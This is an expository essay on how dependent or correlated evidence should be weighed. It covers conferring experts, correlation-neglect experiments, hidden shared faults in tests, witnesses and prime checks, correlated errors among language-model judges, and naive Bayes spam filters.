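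The experts can disagree when Campbell reports no sabotage and Bailey, who knows this, reports sabotage. If there was sabotage, Campbell misses it 20% of the time and Bailey corrects her in 60% of those cases, so this pair of reports has a probability of 12%. If there was none, Campbell is right 80% of the time and Bailey wrongly contradicts her in 10% of those cases, so the probability is 8%. The pair is therefore 1.5 times as probable if there was sabotage. When the experts agree, Bailey may have followed Campbell, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports.

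Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, prove that such advantages exist when only some reports have arrived or when reports conflict. The advantages depend on how the second expert uses the first one's report. In the plane-crash example, algebra shows that both exist exactly when reading Campbell's report makes Bailey more accurate overall. If a wrong report from Campbell raised Bailey's error rate to 60% instead of 40%, her overall error rate would be 20% again, and both advantages would disappear. The gain therefore comes from Bailey's extra information, and when the two experts agree, a listener who already has Campbell's report gets part of that information twice.

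In an experiment, Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 Americans how Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate, and then which version more strongly supported sabotage. They scored each answer against the participant's own assumptions. When both experts reported sabotage, 46% answered correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing. After one report or two conflicting ones, about 35% did.

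Some of these mistakes may be trivial. The median estimates of Bailey's error rate were 15% if Campbell was right and 36% if she was wrong. A person with these exact estimates should prefer the version with conferring, but only for a gain from 80% to 80.8% after one report and from 50% to 51.6% after two conflicting reports.

### Witnesses with a common background

A common background makes the reliability of several people uncertain in the same way, much as a hidden fault affects every reading from one instrument. Pilditch and colleagues cite Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's finding that such dependence can either weaken or strengthen evidence. Agreement between people who share a background is easier to explain by a common error than agreement between people from different backgrounds, but it also makes it more likely that the shared background is sound.

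Suppose that each medical school has a 20% chance of teaching a perfect method of diagnosis, and that graduates of the other schools diagnose a disease at random in half of all patients. If the prior probability of disease is 50%, two positive diagnoses raise it to 69% if the doctors went to different schools and 67% if they went to the same one.

If graduates of bad schools diagnose the disease in only a quarter of patients, the order reverses, and two positive diagnoses give 80% with different schools and 83% with the same school. Two random positives are now rarer, so agreement between two graduates is stronger evidence that their school is good, which makes both diagnoses more credible.

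### Do people correct for shared sources?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann paid students in Bonn for accurate estimates of an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, imprecise signal of the number. One group saw all four signals. The other saw A's signal and three messages, each averaging A's signal with that of one other computer. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's signal can work out the others from the averages.

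In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and their average, 7.75, was the best estimate. The group with messages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Averaging these gives 9.88, because A's signal of 12 then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 among those who saw the signals and 9.1 among those who saw the messages. The true number was 10, so the mistake happened to bring the median closer to the truth in this task, which suggests why people might not learn to avoid it.

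The messages shifted answers in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect of the correlation on a scale from 0 (full correction) to 1 (full neglect), and found a median of 0.68 with messages and 0.05 without. Most participants either corrected almost fully or hardly at all. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the neglect.

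Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people struggle mainly to notice the problem and think it through, rather than to do the arithmetic. Participants had to calculate the computers' messages correctly from example signals before taking part. The neglect disappeared with only two computers and one message, although in that version the message was itself the best estimate. Adding two more messages from the same two computers brought much of it back, even though the calculation was the same. Participants who switched between correlated and uncorrelated tasks, and so had to pay attention to the difference, neglected the correlation much less.

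People can notice that one report depends on another and still give it too much weight. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with a prior of 10% and two investigators who agreed. One investigator was a novice who was right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior who was right 95% of the time. In one case, the second investigator had read the first one's report. Participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 out of 100 in that case and 11 in the other. Yet their average final probabilities were 84% and 87%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

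The correct size of the difference depends on how much the second investigator follows the first. Independent reports give 89%. If reading a colleague's report halves or doubles error rates, as in the plane-crash example, dependent reports give 81% to 83%. Participants should then have lowered their estimate by about 7 points instead of 3. A sample of 80 people is too small to measure such a small gap precisely. Participants who perceived more dependence revised their beliefs slightly less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only 4% of the variation.

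*Shared Evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2019) reports a similar result. Its 196 participants judged whether a patient had a disease from the reports of laboratory technicians, who were right 80% of the time about whether a cell sample contained a marker. The marker was present in 90% of samples from ill patients and 10% of samples from healthy ones. Two positive reports give an 89% probability of disease if the technicians examined different samples and 85% if they examined the same one. Participants' estimates did not depend on whether the technicians examined the same sample. When asked after the first report which sample the second technician should examine, 51% chose a different sample, but 36% chose the same one.

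The participants also revised their beliefs too little in general, so ignoring the overlap did not make them overconfident. Hossain and Okui (2019) show in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* that people who neglect correlation always overvalue correlated signals if they make no other error, but may not if they also think the signals are more precise than they are. Finding no overvaluation in an experiment therefore doesn't prove that people allow for correlation.

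Other studies disagree about how well people account for shared sources. Strittmatter and colleagues report that Yousif, Aboody and Keil found in 2018 and 2019 that people trusted a consensus from dependent sources about as much as a genuine one, even when they knew they should discount it. Studies by Mercier and Miton and by Bloomfield and Hales found that people can respond to signs that sources are dependent, for example by valuing opinions more when informants could not see each other's. Pilditch and colleagues report that people seem to judge a common background more accurately than shared evidence.

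Economists now include this error in models of people who take advice from AI systems. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person treats her own judgment and the system's as independent, although both rest partly on the same information, so she mistakes agreement for corroboration. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the correct weights for two equally precise judgments match the earlier correction factor for two correlated signals, but a person who neglects the overlap gives both judgments full weight.

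### Reports that already combine other reports

In all these cases, the listener receives the separate reports and combines them, but often somebody else has already combined them. Suppose Alex and Jessie tell a third friend, Danny, about the weather, and the listener hears only from Danny that a storm is coming. It should still matter whether Alex and Jessie saw the same forecast, but Pilditch and colleagues (2025) argue that Bayesian networks, the standard tool for such problems, cannot determine how much.

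A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. To add Danny, the listener must specify how often he predicts a storm for each combination of reports from Alex and Jessie. Pilditch and colleagues use 70% if both report a storm, 50% if they disagree and 30% if neither does. After Danny's report, the probability of a storm is the same whether Alex and Jessie saw one forecast or two. Pilditch and colleagues conclude that the probabilities can differ only if Danny has a different table in each case, which means supplying the answer the network was supposed to provide.

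That conclusion is too strong, because the result depends on the particular numbers. Danny's chance of predicting a storm rises by 20 points for each friend who reports one, so only the average number of such reports matters. That average is the same for one forecast as for two, and the probability of a storm is 57.2% in both cases. Other tables give different results without any change between the cases:

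| When Danny predicts a storm | Separate forecasts | One forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 50% or 30% of the time, as above | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Only if both friends report one | 81.9% | 76.5% |
| If at least one friend reports one | 62.5% | 63.6% |

So the network does carry the effect of a shared forecast through to Danny's report, and in the last row the shared forecast even makes his report slightly stronger.

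Pilditch and colleagues' deeper point still holds despite this objection. The network represents the listener's beliefs, not Danny's, and the table describes how Danny actually behaves. To derive the table from what Danny should believe after hearing his friends, the listener would also need a rule for when he speaks, and the result would describe an ideal Danny instead of the real one.

Suppose Danny predicts a storm only when he is at least 80% sure. If he thinks his friends saw separate forecasts, their two reports make him 82% sure, so he predicts a storm. If he knows they saw the same forecast, he is only 76% sure and says nothing. A listener who knows Danny's rule, and knows he is mistaken about the forecasts, can still calculate the correct probability, 76%. But that knowledge is hard to get, because Danny may combine reports differently for each topic and each pair of friends. Interpreting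 a blood test also requires knowing its sensitivity, but a laboratory can measure that once for many patients.

Accounting for shared sources is also difficult in practice, because people rarely know who has talked to whom and exact calculations become unmanageable in large networks. Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, such as Alex telling Danny, Danny telling Jessie and Jessie telling Alex. Treating each person on each day as a separate variable removes the loops but makes the network grow with every conversation. Simulations of social networks therefore usually assume that each person's sources are independent, and the simulated people often end up with more extreme beliefs than their evidence justifies.

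Pilditch and colleagues suggest that people can avoid some double-counting by passing on details. If Sue, Janice and Steve each report that John saw a bear on Tuesday at 10 pm, the listener can tell that there was one sighting. If each of them reports only that someone saw a bear, the listener can't tell whether there was one sighting or three. Policymakers who read about "multiple sensitive sources" in Iraq similarly couldn't tell whether the reports shared a source.

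## What happens when every signal shares a hidden error?

A listener who knows that several friends have read the same forecast can allow for it. Often, however, nobody suspects the shared error, a fault such as a broken instrument or a badly run procedure that affects every signal in the same way. People usually leave such a fault out of their calculations because it is improbable. But if the fault makes agreement more likely, each further signal that agrees is also evidence of the fault, and after enough of them the fault becomes the best explanation.

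### A pot that keeps testing positive

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works this out with an invented example in which archaeologists in Britain dig up a Roman-era pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. British clay contains a trace element, and a test for it is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. If the test's errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds of a British origin by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, so ten positive results make a British origin 99.98% probable.

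Now suppose that a few potters in both countries added the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of all finds, and a test on one of them is positive 90% of the time, wherever it comes from. Repeated tests on a pot are independent if we know both its origin and whether it is contaminated in this way, but not if we know only its origin. To get the probability of n positives for each origin, we therefore have to add up both possibilities:

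P(n positives | British) = 0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

P(n positives | Italian) = 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

Since the two origins start out equally probable, the probability that the pot is British is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

| Positive tests in a row | British, ignoring contamination | British, allowing for contamination | Pot is contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
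| 1 | 70% | 69.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95.4% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90.0% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 62.3% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 51.3% | 97% |

Confidence that the pot is British peaks at five positives. The early positives raise it by ruling out most ordinary Italian pots, which rarely test positive several times running. After five, contaminated pots account for 71% of the remaining chance that the pot is Italian. A further positive then mainly helps to separate ordinary British pots from contaminated ones, and it favors contamination, because contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time and ordinary British pots 70%. Given five positives, the probability of a sixth is 70.7% if the pot is British and 72.6% if it is Italian. By the chain rule, the sixth positive has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, so it counts slightly against Britain.

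Some disagreement makes the evidence stronger. Eight positives out of ten give a 98.6% probability of a British origin, compared with 90.0% for ten out of ten. An ordinary British pot gives eight positives slightly more often than a contaminated one, so this result leaves contamination almost as improbable as before.

Gunn and colleagues also vary the assumptions. If 80% of contaminated pots came from Britain, the probability that the pot is British would settle at 80% instead of 50%. If the test still worked a little on contaminated pots, the probability would fall at first and later rise toward 100%, because enough repetitions make even a weak test decisive.

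If a faulty test tells us nothing about the origin, the outcome depends on how often the test gives a positive result when it works and the hypothesis is true (70% for the pot), compared with how often it does so when faulty (90%). If the faulty test gives positives more often, confidence in the hypothesis eventually falls as positives accumulate. If the two rates are equal, confidence levels off. If the faulty test gives positives less often, a long run of them all but rules out the fault, and confidence keeps rising.

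### Witnesses and judges

The same formula applies to an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit from a row of people. Gunn and colleagues take their accuracy figures from experiments with simulated crimes. Witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, 80% of them picked somebody, so an innocent suspect in a row of six has a 13.3% chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues assume that 1% of parades are strongly biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In those parades, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

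From a prior of 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 93.8%. That is the maximum, so no number of unanimous witnesses can make a court 95% sure. With ten, the probability is 59%, and with thirteen it is 52%. Even if only one identity parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, giving a probability of 97.7% rather than 98.3%.

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*. He found the mathematics interesting and accepted that it has some relevance to real problems. But Gunn's team had no data on police lineups, and he suspected that its conclusion about them depended heavily on an independence assumption. He was disturbed by how willing everyone was to apply the result to real cases.

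The 1% chance that a parade is biased and the 90% rate at which witnesses in a biased parade pick the suspect are both assumptions, and the second determines the result. If that rate were only 40%, which is lower than the rate at which witnesses pick a real culprit, ten unanimous witnesses would make guilt 99.9% probable. Gunn and colleagues say that real bias probably comes in degrees, and that they modeled it as all-or-nothing because they lacked the data for a better version. The example still shows that a small chance of strong bias limits what unanimous witnesses can prove. We don't know how many unanimous witnesses it takes before confidence starts to fall in real parades, and few crimes have ten witnesses.

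As one of Gelman's readers pointed out, a lineup is biased even without misconduct if the suspect has a conspicuous feature that every witness notices. If the culprit had blond hair and only one person in the lineup does, a hundred witnesses who choose him provide little more evidence than one.

Ancient Jewish law seems to have had a rule against unanimity. According to the Talmud, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant whom all the judges found guilty. Gunn's team models the court with accuracy figures from research on juries. Each judge votes to convict 75% of guilty defendants and 14% of innocent ones, but 1% of trials are so biased that every judge votes to convict with a probability of 95%. From a prior of 50%, the model gives these probabilities of guilt:

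| Votes to convict, out of 23 | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 21 | 95% |
| 22 | 79% |
| 23 | 59% |

On these figures the rule makes sense, though it should also cover 22 votes, which are weak evidence too. The team warns that judges who talk to each other don't vote independently. Another of Gelman's readers disputed the history, arguing that the passage records one rabbi's view and is usually read to mean only that a court should stay open to new evidence.

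### When repetition stops helping

Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, and it often checks them with the Rabin–Miller test. A prime passes every round, while a number that isn't prime passes a round with probability at most 1/4, and so passes k rounds with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. Sixty-four rounds reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a common target.

All the rounds run on the same computer, however. Gunn and colleagues show that in a simple program for checking primes, the machine instructions that return "prime" and "not prime" differ in a single bit. Using figures from Google on memory errors, they estimate that a given bit flips by accident with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ per second. If the program stays in memory for a month, the probability p that the critical bit has flipped is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, and the program then accepts every number. The risk of accepting a bad number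 becomes

P(accept) = 4⁻ᵏ × (1 − p) + p

After 21 rounds, a memory fault is already the likelier cause of a false acceptance. More rounds can't bring the risk below p, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Confidence levels off here instead of falling, because a prime passes every round whether or not the memory is faulty. Better hardware can reduce the risk further. If the computer stores a parity bit, which reveals any single flipped bit, and checks it ten times a second, the risk after a month falls to about 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

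The physicist E. T. Jaynes had described a similar limit in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory*. In a telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed right in 9,410 of 37,100 trials. Chance alone, at one in five, would give about 7,420 correct guesses with a standard deviation of 77, so her score was 26 standard deviations above chance. The result is about 10¹³⁶ times more likely if her true success rate was 25.4% than if she was only guessing. Someone who considered only these two explanations would have to believe in telepathy, even after starting from odds of 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 against it.

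Jaynes did not believe in telepathy even after an experiment with 37,100 trials seemed to support it, because other explanations, such as deception, predict the same data. Suppose an observer gives telepathy a prior probability of one in a trillion and deception one in a million. The data raise the odds of each explanation over guessing by the same enormous factor, so deception ends up almost certain and telepathy reaches only about one in a million. Another 37,100 trials with the same success rate would not change the odds between the two. The observer could learn more from an experiment that makes deception difficult, because the two explanations would then predict different results.

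German police spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up at dozens of crime scenes, including the scene of a police officer's 2007 murder in Heilbronn. The press called her the Phantom of Heilbronn. In 2009 investigators concluded that the DNA came from a worker who had handled the cotton swabs during production. Each new match had seemed to confirm that one woman was committing the crimes. Investigators could find the mistake by testing unused swabs, but not by collecting more samples with the same swabs.

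### Is varied evidence always better?

The obvious protection against a hidden fault is to use different instruments. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, describe the general principle that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than less varied evidence does, though they and others have found exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is reliable and always correct with probability r. Otherwise it is a "randomizer" that reports a positive with probability a, whatever the truth. As with two doctors from one medical school in the earlier example, a second positive report can be stronger evidence if it comes from the same instrument than if it comes from a new one. If r and a are both 20% and the fact has a prior probability of 50%, the probability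 that the instrument is reliable rises to 38% after one positive report and 76% after two. A second positive from the same instrument is stronger evidence exactly when (1 − a) × (1 − r) is greater than one half, which requires that the instrument is probably a randomizer and that randomizers report positives less than half the time.

The pot example gave the opposite result for the same reason. Repeated agreement favors whichever state of the instrument makes agreement more probable. In this model, a reliable instrument always gives the same result when a test is repeated. The laboratory's test, however, was positive on an ordinary British pot only 70% of the time, and the fault made it more consistent.

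In this model, a second positive report from the same instrument can also lower confidence in a hypothesis if the two reports concern different consequences of it. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior of 50%, and each consequence occurs 30% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. The instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and if it is unreliable it reports a positive 90% of the time. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 54.5%, and a positive report on the second consequence lowers it to 52.3%. Both consequences are improbable even if the hypothesis is true, so a reliable instrument would seldom have confirmed both. The probability that the instrument is reliable therefore falls from 50% to 18% after the first report and to 6% after the second.

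Theoretical support for an instrument can also weaken the evidence it provides. Bovens and Hartmann imagine a scientist who consults an expert about a doubtful instrument and hears of a theory that explains why it should work. The theory makes the instrument more credible, but the theory is also more likely to be true if the hypothesis is true. For example, suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50%. A reliable instrument is always right, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 40% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable regardless of the hypothesis, one positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 77.8%. Now suppose the theory makes the instrument 80% likely to be reliable if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. The average reliability rises to 55%, but the same report raises the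 hypothesis's probability to only 75.9%, because the instrument is now less likely to be reliable when the hypothesis is false, which makes false positives more common.

These results depend on how an unreliable source behaves. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticizes Bovens and Hartmann for treating such sources as randomizers. Many faulty instruments instead always give the same answer. An instrument stuck on one answer repeats its first report about a fact as surely as a reliable one does, so the repetition adds no evidence, and a new instrument is always better for checking that fact again.

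Even with a fairly trustworthy instrument, varied evidence can support a hypothesis less than repeating the same test. Suppose an instrument is 90% likely to be reliable and otherwise is equally likely to be stuck on "yes" or on "no". Two consequences each occur 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. From a prior of 50%, one positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62%. Repeating the test on the same consequence leaves it at 62%, but a positive report on the other consequence lowers it to 59%. Claveau also criticizes Bovens and Hartmann for comparing only full independence with full dependence, since most real sources are somewhere in between.

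### When AI models agree

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and many combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct.

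The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes by the formula for the effective number of signals, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while independence would predict fewer than one such pair. They all gave the same label on 319 pairs, and it was correct on 290, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. An observer who assumed independence would put the odds that a unanimous verdict was correct at about 10,000 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%.

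Hard questions could explain some of this, because any group of judges tends to fail on them together. Kohli allowed for difficulty by dividing the pairs into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them. That explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independence predicts, and using ten groups explained 13.5%. But the sentences that are hard for language models may not be the ones people disagree about, so shared difficulty could account for more. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated, and the panel was then worth 1.94 votes.

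Across three sets of sentences, the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 for people. The comparison somewhat favors the people because Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, one more than the number of models, and the same pool of people had defined the correct labels.

Other tasks give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models for rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, so thirty such estimates are only as informative as 1.65 independent ones. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus.

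#### The same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong, the mistake can still be detected if their answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often the answers match instead. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

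Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and whether one is wrong on a question is independent of whether the other is. If they picked wrong options at random, 2.0% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time when both were wrong, that share would be 3.6%. It would be higher still if they also tended to miss the same questions.

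Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, each makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be shared by all of them.

The team also simulated employers who screen job applicants with language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain all of the difference. But when one model underrates an applicant, the others are likely to do so too.

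Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement may be an artifact, because a question that only one model gets wrong counts as full agreement. The vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which beat 11 of the models but not the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was 75%, and a vote of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

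At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the answer but that no voting rule can recover it. However, 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is less impressive than it sounds.

#### Choosing models from different developers

Combining models from different developers should reduce errors caused by shared training, but the gain may be small. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models accepted the same false statement. That share equals the product of the two error rates plus the covariance of the errors. When a simple classifier read the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation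 from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy matters at least as much as their variety, because two models that each accept 20% of false statements would both accept 4% even if their errors were independent, and lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 removes only 1.6 percentage points from the total.

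In Kohli's panel, too, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers. Variety does help when researchers measure it directly rather than infer it from company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models for dissimilarity and compared them with equally capable groups. The dissimilar groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, though the reduction was modest. On a broad knowledge test, for instance, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions.

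#### Failures that pairwise correlations miss

Correlations between pairs of signals don't determine how often all the signals are wrong together. If three models are each wrong on half the questions, and the errors of any two are independent, all three might be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or never.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a large gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even 3.0% exceeds the prediction. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that makes every model fail at once, like contamination in the pot example. An error in the answer key would have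 the same effect.

No method of choosing among the models' answers can succeed on such a problem, so voting, or sending each question to the most suitable model, can be right on at most 94.8% of this set.

#### Where unanimity is reliable

Unanimous models are sometimes very reliable. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers solved each problem separately. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on 500 mathematics problems, and every time on problems from two years of a competition for strong high-school students. Unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time on graduate-level science questions and 70.2% of the time on a broad knowledge test.

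Liu explains the difference with a formula. Let p be the probability that a model gets a particular question right, which varies between questions. Let s be the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer. For M models,

P(all give the same wrong answer) = sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ

The average error correlation reflects shared difficulty. Suppose four models are each right half the time, with an error correlation of 0.47, the figure Liu measured for models from different developers. All four are then wrong on about 26% of questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent. They agree on a wrong answer on 3.4% of questions if 60% of wrong answers are the most popular one, but on fewer than one question in 30,000 if only 10% are.

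Wrong answers to math problems can be almost any number, so they rarely coincide. Agreement between models is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, even though the models often fail on the same problems. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong answers, so models that get one wrong are more likely to agree. In science, Liu found cases where every model had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit when the question needed a different one.

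#### Errors outside the models

Models can share an error because of the text they are given. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four systems that search company filings for financial limits in loan agreements. When all four reported a limit, a closer reading found one in 138 of 140 sampled filings. When all four reported none, it still found one in 16 of 220. By the study's estimate, all four systems miss the limit in one in eight of the filings that state one. None of the 16 misses came from simply overlooking a clause in the text the systems were given, so better readers of the same text would probably have missed those limits too. Language models also did the closer reading, so an error common to all such models would not show up in these figures.

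Repeated answers from one model share even more of their errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers from a small language model to each question in a set of medical exam questions. All eight agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder, expert-level set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The team then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. Depending on the test, the model changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. If the initial chance of error is 13.4%, a changed answer raises the chance that the original was wrong to roughly 40%, while an unchanged answer still has about an 11% chance of being wrong. Most of the shared mistakes survive because the same model that made them also weighs the new evidence.

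## Why do filters that assume independence often work anyway?

Counting every vote from a unanimous panel of language models as independent evidence leads to overconfidence. Many spam filters count every word in an email as independent evidence, yet they still sort mail well. They use the naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies separate likelihood ratios, as in the method tested in the Massachusetts insurance study. The latent state is whether a message is spam, the signals are its words, and the filter picks the more probable class.

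Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained an early filter of this kind on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones (*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, 1998). It used the 500 most informative features, partly because using fewer features weakens the dependence between them. Losing a real message is much worse than seeing a junk one, so the filter discarded a message only if its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%.

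Judging by the reported percentages, the filter caught 165 of 175 junk messages and wrongly discarded 5 of 76 legitimate ones when it used words alone. Adding about 35 phrases such as "be over 21" reduced the wrongly discarded messages to four. Also adding about 20 other features, such as the sender's type of domain and the time of arrival, reduced them to zero and increased the junk messages caught to 172.

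The words-only result also shows that the probabilities were wrong. If they had been right, fewer than one in 1,000 discarded messages would have been legitimate, but 5 of 170 were. Part of the gap arose because junk made up 91% of the training mail but only 70% of the test mail. Even after correcting for that, we would expect less than one mistake. Sahami and colleagues doubted the accuracy of the probabilities, but they judged the threshold reasonable after examining the values.

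### How a phrase inflates the score

Suppose half of all messages are spam, and the phrase "limited time offer expires" appears in 30% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Suppose also that its four words appear nowhere else. The phrase has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a message that contains it has a 75% probability of being spam. A filter that treats the words as independent multiplies by 3 for each one and gets odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%. If it counts every occurrence and the message repeats the phrase, the odds become 6,561 to 1, or 99.98%, even if spammers and honest senders who use the phrase are equally likely to repeat it. For a four-word phrase that is three times as common in legitimate mail, the filter errs in the other direction and gives 1.2% instead of 25%.

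Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described a filter for his own mail that combines the fifteen most telling words in each message. In his mail, a message containing "sex" had a 97% probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 99% probability. He calculated 99.97% for a message with both, which is correct only if the words are conditionally independent. If every message with "sexy" also contained "sex", the probability would be 99%, and the chance that the message was legitimate would be 32 times what he calculated.

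When the words in a message are dependent, the product of their ratios is only a score, much like the points that other filters assigned. Graham preferred probabilities to points because nobody knows what a point means. In one spam message that he analyzed, all fifteen words had a spam probability of 99%, which gives odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. His roughly 8,000 training messages could not justify such confidence. The filter nevertheless missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and discarded no legitimate ones. He set the threshold at 90% but found that the exact value hardly mattered, because few messages scored in the middle of the range.

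### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

A classifier that only has to choose a class can use an inaccurate probability, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) give the example of a case whose true probability of belonging to a class is 51%. A classifier that estimates 99% is far off but still makes the best possible choice.

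Their general condition covers two classes and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let p be the true probability that a particular message is spam. Let S be the prior probability of spam multiplied by the probability of each word given spam, and let L be the same product for legitimate mail. Naive Bayes then makes the best possible decision about that message exactly when

p ≥ ½ and S ≥ L, or p ≤ ½ and S ≤ L

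A filter makes the correct decision as long as S/L and the true odds are on the same side of 1, even if they differ and its probabilities are therefore wrong.

Domingos and Pazzani also prove that the condition holds in half of the space of possible values of p, S and L. A program that called every message spam would also be right in half of that space, so this result is not very reassuring. Naive Bayes does better in practice because overcounting often moves the odds further in a direction that was already correct. For example, if all the words in a message point toward spam, counting some of them twice raises the odds of spam.

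Sometimes naive Bayes exaggerates the evidence by the same factor in every case. In the earlier model of equally correlated measurements, the naive change in log-odds is always a constant multiple of the correct change, 3.7 times for ten signals with a correlation of 0.3. Naive Bayes then ranks all cases correctly, but it does not exaggerate the prior, so the right threshold changes. If the prior is 10%, a naive score of 99.7% corresponds to a true probability of 50%, so a filter that acts at 99.7% makes the same decisions as an exact calculation that acts at 50%.

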